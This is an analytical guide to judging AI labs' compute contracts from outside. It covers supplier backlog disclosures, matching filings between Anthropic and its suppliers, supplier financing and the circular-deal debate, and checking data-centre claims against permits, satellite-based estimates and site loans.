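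The September 2026 press release gave the new backlog total of $664 billion but not the share Oracle expected to earn within a year. If that share stayed at 12%, Oracle would earn about $80 billion by August 2027; at 13%, it would earn about $86 billion. *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account by 龙 of that month's investor call, reports that finance chief Hilary Maxson said about half the backlog would become revenue within 36 months. The comparable share in May was 46%. Maxson also said that revenue from the newest contracts would start in fiscal 2028 or later.

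If the backlog includes the whole $300 billion OpenAI contract, the August 2025 column shows that the contract's five years can't be the first five after signing. Oracle expected $314 billion from all its customers in the five years to August 2030. OpenAI's $300 billion would leave $14 billion for everyone else, although Oracle already had $138 billion of backlog before the jump. If other customers accounted for even $60 billion of the $314 billion, $46 billion of OpenAI's payments would come after August 2030. A contract that reaches full size in 2027 or 2028 and runs into the early 2030s fits the schedule much better.

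OpenAI had paid for very little of the contract by mid-2026. Oracle's revenue in the year to 31 May 2026 was $67.4 billion, and no customer provided 10% of it. OpenAI therefore accounted for less than about $6.7 billion, or 2% of the contract, even if all its spending with Oracle fell under this agreement. A forecaster who assumed that OpenAI would spend $60 billion on the contract that year would have overestimated by a factor of at least about nine.

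The 10% limit should become more informative as deliveries grow. Oracle expects at least $90 billion of revenue in the year to May 2027. If OpenAI accounts for $9 billion or more of it, Oracle will have to disclose the amount in its next annual report, though it may still call OpenAI "a customer".

### Microsoft's statement about OpenAI's share

Microsoft made the calculation much easier in January 2026, when it told investors that about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog at the end of December came from OpenAI. That share is about $280 billion.

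The figure is consistent with the announced contract. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. If the whole $250 billion went into backlog and OpenAI had used little of it by December, the remaining $30 billion or so would come from earlier contracts.

An outsider with only the quarterly totals would have done worse. Microsoft's commercial backlog started the quarter at $392 billion and rose by $233 billion, less than the value of the OpenAI contract alone. Anthropic's $30 billion commitment to Microsoft, announced in November, should have pushed the total up further. The net increase was smaller than the new business because the backlog also falls as Microsoft earns revenue from existing contracts, and it earns a large amount each quarter.

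Microsoft expected to earn about a quarter of its commercial backlog within 12 months, but the fraction is probably lower for OpenAI's 45% share. A quarter of OpenAI's $280 billion would be $70 billion, more than three times the annualised revenue of about $20 billion that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had forecast for the end of 2025. OpenAI is unlikely to have agreed to pay Microsoft that much in a year. Other customers tend to have shorter contracts, so Microsoft earns more of their share early, which raises the average.

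OpenAI's share of Microsoft's contracted total is as of 31 December 2025 and shouldn't be applied to a later total, because new contracts with other customers would reduce the share even if OpenAI's commitment stayed the same.

### Where the inference goes wrong

The most common mistake is to attribute the whole increase in a supplier's backlog to one customer. Oracle's backlog grew by another $209 billion in the year after the first jump. Some of that may be OpenAI's, but Oracle attributed the increase in at least one quarter to other companies. A cautious estimate for OpenAI would stay at $300 billion, or about 45% of the August 2026 total, until Oracle discloses a larger share. Even that is slightly too high if OpenAI had already used part of the contract.

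Backlog also leaves out optional purchases and, in Oracle's case, certain variable charges. If the amount in a press release is larger than the rise in backlog, the difference may be an option the customer hasn't used.

Changes to old contracts are harder to detect. If a lab cut its commitment by $50 billion in the same quarter that another customer signed for $60 billion, the supplier would report a $10 billion rise in backlog, and readers couldn't see the cut. If a lab spread its payments over seven years instead of five, the total wouldn't change. The expected timing might shift, but new contracts from other customers could offset that. A stable backlog is poor evidence that nobody has renegotiated.

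Oracle's whole backlog can't be converted accurately to gigawatts at a single price, because its contracts don't all cover the same things. In some of its large AI contracts, the customer pays for the chips in advance or supplies its own. Oracle put the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in these contracts at $75 billion in June 2026. When a customer supplies the chips, Oracle charges only for housing and running them, so $10 billion of that backlog represents far more capacity than $10 billion under a contract that includes the chips.

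The most serious problem is that a customer may not be able to pay. A supplier can count a contract in its backlog only if it thinks it will probably collect the money, but it doesn't then reduce the backlog by the chance of default, so a contract with a 20% chance of failing can go in at full value. Oracle warned in its annual report that some customers may have heavy debts and that its cloud infrastructure business depends more on a few large customers.

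Oracle would still owe rent on long leases if a large customer failed. Its commitments under signed leases that had not yet begun rose from $99.8 billion in August 2025 to $260 billion in May 2026, substantially all for data centres. These leases run for 15 to 19 years. If a five-year customer contract began with the lease and the rent were the same each year, two thirds to three quarters of the rent would fall due after the customer could leave.

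Reselling OpenAI's capacity would reduce Oracle's loss if OpenAI defaulted. Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said on the September call that every AI chip whose contract expired that quarter had been renewed or resold at a price 20% higher, and that most were at least four years old. This suggests that Oracle could find other tenants for some of OpenAI's capacity. It is weak evidence that Oracle could resell all 4.5 gigawatts, because releasing that much at once could lower prices, and OpenAI would probably default only if demand for AI had fallen.

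### Oracle's answer to doubts about funding

Investors have worried about whether OpenAI can pay Oracle under this contract and whether Oracle can afford to build what it has sold.

Oracle addressed the first worry in February 2026, just after announcing plans to raise up to $50 billion during the year. Its shares had risen about 2% in early trading when it posted that Nvidia's deal with OpenAI had no effect on Oracle's finances and that it was confident OpenAI could raise money and meet its commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that the shares closed lower after the post reminded investors that the data centres were for OpenAI.

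Soon afterwards, in March, OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork as it inches closer to stock* (Wheatley, 2026). That would cover about two years of the Oracle contract at its average rate, if OpenAI spent the money on nothing else. OpenAI would have to pay for the later years from revenue or further fundraising.

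On 20 November 2026 Oracle addressed the second worry by posting a statement that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It credited a capital raise earlier that month and said it also had vendor financing in place, which lets it pay equipment suppliers over time. Oracle said that further talks with vendors were only additional options and that any media report to the contrary would be wrong.

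The post went up one minute after US markets closed, and Oracle didn't say which reports it meant, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). Oracle's shares rose as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading.

The statement is good evidence that the contract was still in force on that date. Investors could also sue Oracle if it knew that its claims to have secured the money and to have the financing in place were false. US law protects many forecasts that carry suitable warnings, as Oracle's did, but these claims describe the present.

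Oracle's published numbers allow a rough test for the current financial year. It expected to spend no more than $70 billion of its own cash on capital projects in the year to May 2027. By the end of August it had spent $17.97 billion, after subtracting customer prepayments, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That leaves up to $52 billion for the remaining nine months.

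Oracle's operations brought in $23 billion in the quarter to August, of which about $10.5 billion came from those prepayments. If operations brought in the other $12.5 billion again in each of the next three quarters, they would provide $37.5 billion, leaving Oracle about $14.5 billion short. Dividends and maturing debt could raise the shortfall to roughly $26 billion.

The November raise brought in $20 billion. Oracle also held $31 billion in cash at the end of May and sold $20 billion of shares over the summer. So the claim is believable for this year, unless chips or construction cost much more than Oracle expects.

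Oracle's ability to fund the rest of the contract is harder to test. The company doesn't expect to take in more cash than it spends until the second half of fiscal 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028). It disclosed neither the cost of completing OpenAI's capacity nor the amount of vendor financing, so outsiders can't compare its total funding with its needs.

Oracle called its November raise "final", but its earlier plans are a reason for caution. In March 2026 it repeated that it planned to raise up to $50 billion in debt and equity that year and didn't expect to issue bonds beyond that amount. By late November it had raised about $70 billion: $30 billion in February, $20 billion over the summer and $20 billion in November. Growth doesn't obviously explain the increase, because Oracle had said that most of the AI contracts it added in the meantime wouldn't require it to raise more money. Its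 costs may have risen, or it may have wanted a larger reserve.

The statement doesn't give the value, length, minimum or cancellation terms of OpenAI's contract, or mention whether OpenAI can pay. It concerns Oracle's ability to build, so it doesn't show that the $300 billion is safe. The more Oracle borrows to build for OpenAI, the more it stands to lose if OpenAI stops paying.

### OpenAI's own totals

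OpenAI has published several totals for its compute plans, and they don't measure the same thing.

| Date | Total | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500bn | Planned investment in Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and others | Four years |
| September 2025 | over $400bn | Planned investment in Stargate sites with nearly 7 GW | Three years |
| November 2025 | about $1.4tn | OpenAI's "commitments", according to Altman | Eight years |
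| February 2026 | about $600bn | Target for compute spending, which CNBC said OpenAI had given investors | To 2030 |

The two Stargate totals are investment plans. Other companies were to provide much of the money, and OpenAI would pay for the capacity over time. Adding the $500 billion to OpenAI's contracts would count the same data centres twice, once as construction spending and again as OpenAI's rent.

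The $1.4 trillion was closer to a total for what OpenAI expected to pay, but it can't all have been firm. The agreements in the table that had a published price by then total about $610 billion. Much of the rest must have been for chips and sites without a published price, including those covered by Nvidia's letter of intent and Broadcom's term sheet. Under the classes used for Anthropic's commitments, a large part of the $1.4 trillion counts as estimated, although Altman called it commitments.

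Much of the drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion comes from the shorter period that the new total covers. Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year, or $875 billion for the five years from 2026 to 2030, which makes the reduction about a third rather than more than half. If OpenAI had always expected to spend more in the later years, the reduction would be smaller still, and there may have been none, so the new total alone doesn't show that OpenAI cancelled anything.

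Readers can also check the $600 billion target against the contracts. With Amazon's extra $100 billion, the priced agreements come to about $720 billion, before OpenAI pays for any AMD or Broadcom chips. OpenAI could honour all of them and stay within its target only if at least $120 billion fell outside the target period. This is plausible because the Amazon expansion runs to about 2034 and Oracle's schedule suggests payments in the early 2030s. But it leaves little of the $600 billion for the 16 gigawatts of AMD and Broadcom chips, so OpenAI probably expected to buy many of those later, pay for them through other companies, or not buy them all.

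## Compare what the two parties say about the same contract

Outsiders can read only the supplier's account of most of OpenAI's contracts, but since October 2026 they have been able to read both parties' accounts of many of Anthropic's. Anthropic describes its suppliers in its prospectus, and most of those suppliers file their own reports, so readers can check one account against the other.

### How to match two filings

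1. Take the contract's date, amount, length, capacity and location from the lab's filing.
2. Search the supplier's filings for the lab's name, then for phrases such as "a customer" or "a private company".
3. Look for at least two details that agree, such as the amount and the month of signing. A single round number could be a coincidence.
4. Put both figures on the same basis, with the same date and either two minimums or two ceilings.
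5. Check both companies' press releases, which may name a party that the filings don't.

The second party's document can add details about a contract, as it did for one of Anthropic's chip agreements. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of capacity from 2027. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Broadcom disclosed the same deal in a filing that day and put the capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts. Broadcom added that Anthropic's use of the capacity "is dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". The parties, date and starting year match, so the two documents clearly describe the same deal, but a forecaster also needs the capacity figure and the condition in Broadcom's filing.

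Matching terms in both companies' filings are strong evidence that the contract existed in that form on that date, because each company is liable for its own filing. The match doesn't show that the supplier has delivered anything. The two accounts also aren't fully independent, since companies often agree on how to describe a contract before either publishes.

Most mismatches have ordinary explanations. For example, SpaceX put Anthropic's monthly fee at $1.25 billion in May, and Anthropic put it at about $3.1 billion in October, after the companies had expanded the deal. A mismatch is suspicious only if the two companies disagree about the same term as of the same date.

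If only one company mentions a contract, the other has usually decided that the contract is too small to matter to its own investors. That silence is weak evidence that the contract doesn't exist, and readers can infer almost nothing from it about the contract's size.

### Eighteen relationships

On 13 November 2026, Cape Fear Advisors published a comparison of Anthropic's prospectus, as amended three days earlier, with everything its suppliers, investors and landlords had filed with the SEC that year. Cape Fear treated each relationship separately, so Google's shareholding and cloud contract count as two.

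| Who names the other party | Relationships | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
| Only Anthropic | 8 | Google, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Only the other company | 4 | Akamai |
| Neither | 2 | CoreWeave; a lessor's warrant valued at $1.128bn |

The totals depend on the counting rules. For example, Nvidia named Anthropic in a quarterly report in November 2025, before the comparison period began. If the period had started two months earlier, five relationships would have been in the first row and seven in the second. Still, no reasonable change to the rules would make it normal for both sides to name each other. Searching only Anthropic's prospectus would miss six of the 18 names, and searching only the other companies' filings would miss ten.

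For seven suppliers, Cape Fear Advisors also compared the yearly value of the contract with the supplier's revenue.

| Supplier | Contract's yearly value as a share of revenue | How the supplier refers to Anthropic in its 2026 filings |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale | about 2,300% | By name |
| SpaceX | 63% | By name in its prospectus, "Customer B" in its quarterly report |
| Akamai | 39% | By name |
| Broadcom | 39% | By name in April, "our customer" in its quarterly report |
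| Alphabet | 4.1% | "a private company" |
| Microsoft | 2.1% | Not by name |
| Amazon | 1.5% | By name |

Suppliers tend to name Anthropic when the contract is large for them, as expected under the materiality test. Amazon is the exception, because it names Anthropic even though the contract isn't large for it. Its investment may explain this, since it valued its Anthropic holdings at about a third of its 2025 revenue. But Alphabet could have a holding of similar relative size and doesn't name Anthropic, so the investment alone may not be the reason.

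The pattern also holds only in documents that a particular event requires, such as a current report or a prospectus. Akamai and Amazon name Anthropic in their quarterly reports. SpaceX and Broadcom do not, although their contracts are at least as large for them as Akamai's is for Akamai. Nscale hasn't yet filed a quarterly report.

Seven suppliers are too few to establish a rule. If two of them had stayed silent for reasons unrelated to size, there would still be a one-in-seven chance that both were among the three with the smallest contracts. The percentages are also rough. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, twice SpaceX's 2025 revenue, so the 63% must have been calculated from a lower fee or a later revenue figure. SpaceX would be on the same side of the gap either way.

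CoreWeave may be a counterexample. In April it announced a multi-year contract with Anthropic, worth about $6.8 billion according to press reports. Spread evenly over five years, each year's share would be roughly a quarter of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue of about $5 billion. Yet Cape Fear Advisors found the relationship mentioned only in an investor presentation and in press releases that CoreWeave "furnished" to the SEC, a category that carries less legal liability than a filing. CoreWeave isn't among the seven suppliers in the size comparison.

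### Akamai, Alphabet and SpaceX

The best evidence that size matters comes from Akamai, which signed two contracts with the same customer and treated them differently. In May 2026 it announced a seven-year cloud contract with a "leading frontier model provider". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Inks $1.8 Billion Computing Deal With Akamai* (2026) identified the customer as Anthropic, citing anonymous sources. The contract is worth about $260 million a year, or 6% of Akamai's revenue.

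In September Akamai signed an $11.6 billion contract with Anthropic, also for seven years, and named Anthropic in a Form 8-K. Akamai described the agreement as "no longer immaterial in amount or significance", which closely follows the wording of the SEC's exemption for small contracts. Cape Fear Advisors put the contract's yearly value at $1.66 billion. Akamai's disclosure habits and lawyers probably didn't change much in four months, so the larger amount is the most likely reason for the change in disclosure, though Anthropic may also have become more willing to let suppliers use its name.

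Akamai, the supplier, disclosed details that Anthropic had no reason to publish. Akamai expected to spend about $5.5 billion on equipment and other capital costs for the contract, according to *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Akamai also gave Anthropic a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to about 5% of Akamai at $111.33 a share. Two fifths of the warrant depends on the $11.6 billion commitment, and the rest depends on expanding the contract by up to $9 billion.

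A warrant works like a discount whose size depends on the share price. If Akamai's shares rose to twice the exercise price, the part of the warrant linked to the existing contract would be worth about $340 million to Anthropic. That is about 3% of the contract's value, so $11.6 billion remains a fair measure of the cost.

Alphabet's filings report a $20.0 billion commitment to an unnamed "private company" and attribute investment gains "largely" to a private company as well. Zinner found in Anthropic's prospectus that Google has promised Anthropic up to $20 billion of further financing. The matching amount suggests that Alphabet's $20 billion is money it may invest in Anthropic, not money that Anthropic will pay for compute, so comparing it with Anthropic's $121.3 billion minimum would be a mistake.

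Anthropic has been a listed company since 18 November, so Alphabet will have to name it or describe it differently in its annual report for 2026, which is due by about the start of March 2027.

Readers can test whether SpaceX's "Customer B" is Anthropic by checking its payments for the third quarter. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic owed the full $1.25 billion a month from July, or $3.75 billion for the quarter, so Customer B's payments should be at least that large if it is Anthropic. The result would also help identify who supplied the $5.0 billion of compute that Anthropic's accounts list under short-term commitments for that quarter without naming a supplier. SpaceX is an obvious candidate for most of it because its contract has a 90-day exit right.

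### One set of notes, two values

Two companies can also agree on a contract's terms but value it differently. Amazon holds all of Anthropic's outstanding convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Cape Fear Advisors found that on 30 September 2026, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. The difference is $15.7 billion, or 12% of Anthropic's figure.

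The original loans were small by comparison. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and $6.2 billion of these had not converted by June 2026 because converting them would have taken Amazon above its 12% ownership cap. Nearly all the notes' value therefore comes from the right to receive Anthropic shares, which had no market price in September.

Each company had to estimate the value of the notes. Anthropic later proposed a range of $70 to $78 per share for its listing. Anthropic's estimate works out at about $70.91 per share, just above the bottom of that range, and Amazon's at about $79.44, above the top. Amazon's inputs included "anticipated securities offerings". Accounting rules also require Anthropic to consider its own credit risk when it values what it owes. These differences in method could explain some of the gap, but neither company has fully explained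 it.

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 in November. At that price the notes would convert into about $153 billion of shares, which is closer to Amazon's estimate. That doesn't prove Amazon was right in September, because the company's value could have risen over the following seven weeks.

Amazon itself also used two different prices. It valued its preferred shares in Anthropic at $56.40 each, adjusted for conversion into common shares, because it carries them at the last transaction price it could observe. At the price Amazon used for the notes, the preferred shares would have been valued at about $130 billion instead of $92.5 billion. The $38 billion difference is more than twice the gap between the two companies' figures.

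Neither company's September figures had been fully audited, but an audit might not remove the difference, because auditors check whether an estimate is reasonable, and two different estimates can both be reasonable. The principal, signing date and number of shares are safer to match between the two companies' disclosures than the value.

The revaluations also distort Anthropic's profits. Anthropic recorded a non-cash charge of $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 because its notes had become more valuable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the company's roughly $80 billion loss in the first half to the same cause and reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the period. The cash figures are a better guide to whether Anthropic can pay for its compute.

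### How supplier financing hides the price

A supplier that also lends to a lab or buys its shares can lower the effective price of compute without changing the contract. Suppose a lab agrees to pay $10 billion for compute, and the supplier pays $1 billion for $800 million worth of the lab's shares. The lab has in effect received a $200 million discount, but the contract still shows $10 billion. An outsider can detect this by comparing what the supplier paid per share with what unconnected investors paid at about the same time.

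Three suppliers have promised Anthropic further financing.

| Supplier | Maximum | Conditions | What the supplier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $42bn | Only for paying chip rent | Notes at 9% interest |
| Google | $20bn, until December 2030 | Revenue targets and terms in certain compute agreements with other companies | Shares, or interest-free notes above its ownership cap |
| Amazon | $15bn, until about May 2029 | Capacity milestones, $5bn at a time | Shares, or interest-free notes above its ownership cap |

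These amounts are separate from the shares the cloud companies have already bought. Zinner found that in 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares and Amazon about $5 billion. The $20 billion from Google falls by up to $10 billion if Google used its option to buy more shares alongside the public offering.

The financing doesn't reliably offset Anthropic's commitments, because Google can defer the part tied to revenue targets. If Anthropic's sales fell, it might miss a target and lose access to that money when it needed it most, yet it would still owe Google the full cloud minimum. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders can't work out how far sales would have to fall for it to miss one.

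Amazon's funding depends on capacity milestones, and the two companies' filings leave some doubt about which company must meet them. Zinner, working from Anthropic's prospectus, describes milestones that Anthropic meets, while Cape Fear Advisors, working from Amazon's quarterly report, describes Amazon delivering compute. Both could be accurate if a milestone requires Amazon to deliver capacity and Anthropic to accept it. If a milestone depends only on Amazon's delivery, Amazon could delay its own $5 billion payment by delivering late.

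Anthropic warned that, under Broadcom's terms, certain defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due immediately and restrict its use of the notes, according to 财联社's *Anthropic上市文件披露：博通将提供最高420亿美元融资* (2026), a Chinese account of the draft prospectus. Anthropic has also paid cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. It acknowledged that Broadcom's roles as both supplier and financier create a potential conflict of interest.

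Amazon's older loans to Anthropic include a right of set-off, which lets Amazon recover the money when the loans fall due by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. If Amazon owed Anthropic $7 billion at that point, it could cancel the $6.2 billion of loans and pay only $0.8 billion. Anthropic would still have earned $7 billion, but an outsider who looked only at the cash would think it had earned far less.

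Amazon has no reason to do this now, because the same loans convert into shares worth more than 20 times as much. If Anthropic's shares lost nearly all their value, the right would put Amazon in a better position than lenders who had to wait for cash.

### Following one dollar

Suppose an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom $1 of chip rent.

1. Anthropic gives Broadcom a $1 note instead of cash.
2. Anthropic now has the use of the chips and a debt of $1. Broadcom has a claim on Anthropic for $1, but no money has moved.
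3. Broadcom adds interest every quarter. After five years at the 9% rate that Rijo found in the contract, the debt is $1.56, or $1.90 at the 13% breach rate.
4. Anthropic repays the debt with money from customers or from new investors, or Broadcom converts it into Anthropic shares.

Who paid for the compute depends on where the money in the last step comes from. If customers' payments cover the $1.56, Broadcom has only let Anthropic pay late, at a high price. If Broadcom takes shares, it has exchanged compute for part of the company and received no money from customers.

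A total that includes only the rent leaves out the 56 cents of interest. A total can also count the same dollar more than once, because that dollar can appear in Broadcom's expected income, in Anthropic's lease commitments and later in Anthropic's debt.

Outside lenders pay for many of the chips. In October 2026 three banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Broadcom receives cash from another party when it sells the chips.

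But Broadcom keeps some of the risk. It has promised "residual value support", which normally means covering part of the shortfall if the chips are worth less than the lenders assumed. The support equals the first-lien debt, the part that lenders can recover first. In an earlier arrangement of about $35 billion, Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion, or 83%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could have to give back some of what it earned from the sale.

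### Whether the deals are circular

Critics call such deals circular because a supplier funds a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier reports growth, which may raise its share price and help it finance the next customer. In their view, some demand for AI chips exists only because the sellers pay for it.

Broadcom's relationship with Anthropic is a good example for the critics. trend's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chips* (2026) reported that Anthropic would provide about a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027. Broadcom expects that revenue to be roughly $115 billion for the fiscal year, so Anthropic's share would be about $38 billion. Broadcom has offered Anthropic up to $42 billion in credit, slightly more than it expects to earn from Anthropic in a year. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at Rothschild, called the arrangement a "concentrated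 bet" on whether the two companies can earn enough to support the financing. Dina's *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (2026) used the same phrase to summarise the arrangement.

Competition can spread the practice. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told reporters that Nvidia was using a lot of its own money in this way and that Broadcom had to follow. Besides investing in OpenAI, Nvidia buys stakes in cloud companies and rents their unsold capacity, trend reported. Renting back unused chips fits the charge better than a loan does, because the chip company is paying for capacity that no outside customer wanted.

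Defenders reply that customers ultimately pay the bills, and Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 support them. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent 55% of it on compute and infrastructure. A year earlier it had spent about twice its revenue. By the end of June it had not drawn any of Google's $20 billion, and Mowshowitz calculated that it still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. A company that depended on its suppliers' money to pay them would have spent far more of it.

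The financing that Broadcom, Google and Amazon have promised is also small next to Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments. It could reach $77 billion, or about 9%. The share is larger in Broadcom's contract, where its notes could cover about a quarter of the $161.2 billion of rent on its equipment.

The same defence is weaker for OpenAI. According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary of its audited 2025 accounts, which became public through press reports, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, which also owns part of the company. Only about 9% of the revenue came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, so most of the demand was real. But revenue from everyone else covered only about 35% of the costs, and OpenAI needed investors' money or existing cash for most of the rest.

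Anthropic's good first half doesn't settle the question for later years either. Its bill for the 12 months after September 2026 is about as large as its current annual revenue, and much of the equipment that Broadcom's notes would pay for won't arrive until 2027. Kahn noted that customers could also cut back in the meantime.

Four kinds of evidence would help decide between the two views:

- How much of a lab's revenue comes from its suppliers' own use of its models. Sales that pass through a supplier's cloud platform to other customers should count as outside demand.
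- Whether cash from customers covers the cash that the lab pays for compute. Anthropic's first annual report should allow this comparison for the whole of 2026.
- How many notes Anthropic issues to Broadcom. A few could be a sensible way to keep cash in reserve. If Anthropic used notes for most of its rent while its sales were slowing, the critics' case would be much stronger.
- Whether the customers can afford the service from their own income. A start-up that buys Claude with money from one of Anthropic's suppliers looks like an outside customer in Anthropic's accounts, but its payments are part of the same circle.

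The last of these is the hardest to find, because most start-ups don't publish accounts. Large businesses are easier to assess. If a lab's growth comes mainly from companies that pay for AI out of their own profits, the lab has a good answer to the charge.

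## Check the contract against buildings, chips and power

The companies that write the filings have an interest in how a contract looks. But a large data centre needs permits and can draw as much power as a city, so it also leaves evidence that neither party fully controls. Outsiders can use this evidence to check whether a contract's headline figure is plausible and whether the supplier is delivering what it sold.

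### Public records of a site

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment, generators, and when they appeared | Can't show what is inside |
| Building permits | Number of buildings and planned completion dates | Plans change |
| Air permits | Number and size of generators or gas turbines | May name only the power company |
| Grid connection requests | Megawatts wanted, and where | Developers never build many of the projects |
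| Utility commission cases | Length and minimum payments of a power contract | Often heavily redacted |
| Chip sales | Roughly how many chips each large company owns | Seldom show which site has them |
| Bond and loan documents | Lease length, tenant and guarantor | Exist only if the site borrows separately |

Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists some of the registers to search, including federal environmental records and California's air permits.

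Data centres normally need an air permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. The application gives the size of each generator and often includes blueprints. A gap in the permits can result from a pause by the regulator rather than a lack of applications. In September 2026 the governor of Texas told the state's environmental regulator to pause permits for data centres. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the research firm Cleanview, which checks the state's database daily, saw no permits for data-centre gas plants for almost two months. The regulator resumed its reviews in November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

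Grid connection requests are much weaker evidence, because developers often ask for power in several places and build in one. Data centres had asked the utility AEP Ohio for about 30 gigawatts. Requests fell to about 13 gigawatts after state regulators made large data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less.

A utility commission case can reveal a customer's minimum commitment for electricity, but not for compute. In late 2025 the utility DTE asked Michigan's commission to approve contracts for 1.4 gigawatts at Saline Township, one of OpenAI's planned sites. DTE redacted much of the public copy, but disclosed that the customer must stay for 19 years and pay for at least 80% of the contracted capacity. The customer was Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary, so a search for "OpenAI" among the contracts' parties would have found nothing.

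### How Epoch AI estimates power, chips and cost

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the most detailed free estimates of large AI data centres. It separates IT power, which the servers and network equipment use, from facility power, which also covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the process:

1. Find the site through news, company statements or satellite images. Rows of cooling units, backup generators and a nearby substation distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.
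2. Date the construction. Free, low-resolution images are good enough to show land clearing and new roofs.
3. Buy sharper images and count the cooling units and their fans. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
4. Divide the total cooling capacity by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get IT power. Multiply that by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, to get facility power.
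5. Work out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time, assuming they start work about three months after their sale. Divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.
6. Multiply each gigawatt of IT power by $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. A gigawatt of facility power costs about $30 billion, because it supports fewer servers.
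7. Compare the results with permits and company statements.

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow in a permit document converts to about 212 megawatts.

The method is usually less accurate than that. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so when it estimates 100 megawatts, the true value is usually between about 70 and 140. Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with another figure, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it adjusted the model using the same comparison data, so errors at new sites could be larger.

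Misidentifying a building's cooling system can make a power estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It caught the mistake because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed. The model can't estimate power for some standard Amazon buildings because they have no cooling fans visible from above.

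In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power. The largest was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. A site's absence from the database is therefore weak evidence against a supplier's claim to have it.

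Other researchers would find it hard to repeat the work exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its comparable model to companies instead of publishing it.

### Loans for single sites

Loan documents can provide a check on the cost estimates and disclose terms that photographs cannot show. Many data-centre owners set up a separate company for each site, which borrows against the future rent. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified five projects financed this way whose capacity Fluidstack will lease for Anthropic's use.

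| Site | Owner or developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2bn | $8.5m |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7bn | $8.4m |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3bn | $7.7m |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25bn | $13.3m |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7bn | $13.3m |

The debt averages $10.6 million per megawatt, close to Epoch AI's construction estimate of $12 million. At River Bend and Meridian Arc, the debt alone exceeds the estimate, so those sites probably cost more than average, or the loans also cover interest and reserves.

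Investors also committed $34.5 billion of debt for the Google chips that will go into these buildings. The two kinds of debt total $49.7 billion for 1,428 megawatts, or about $35 billion a gigawatt. Epoch AI's model gives $38 billion a gigawatt. Owners usually also put in some of their own money, so the model's estimate may be a little low, but it is clearly not wrong by a factor of two.

The Lake Mariner financing also shows that Fluidstack's lease lasts ten years, with two five-year extension options, and that rent starts as TeraWulf delivers each building. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment towards the debt. These terms are between TeraWulf, Fluidstack and Google. Anthropic has its own contract with Fluidstack, which could differ in length and exit rights.

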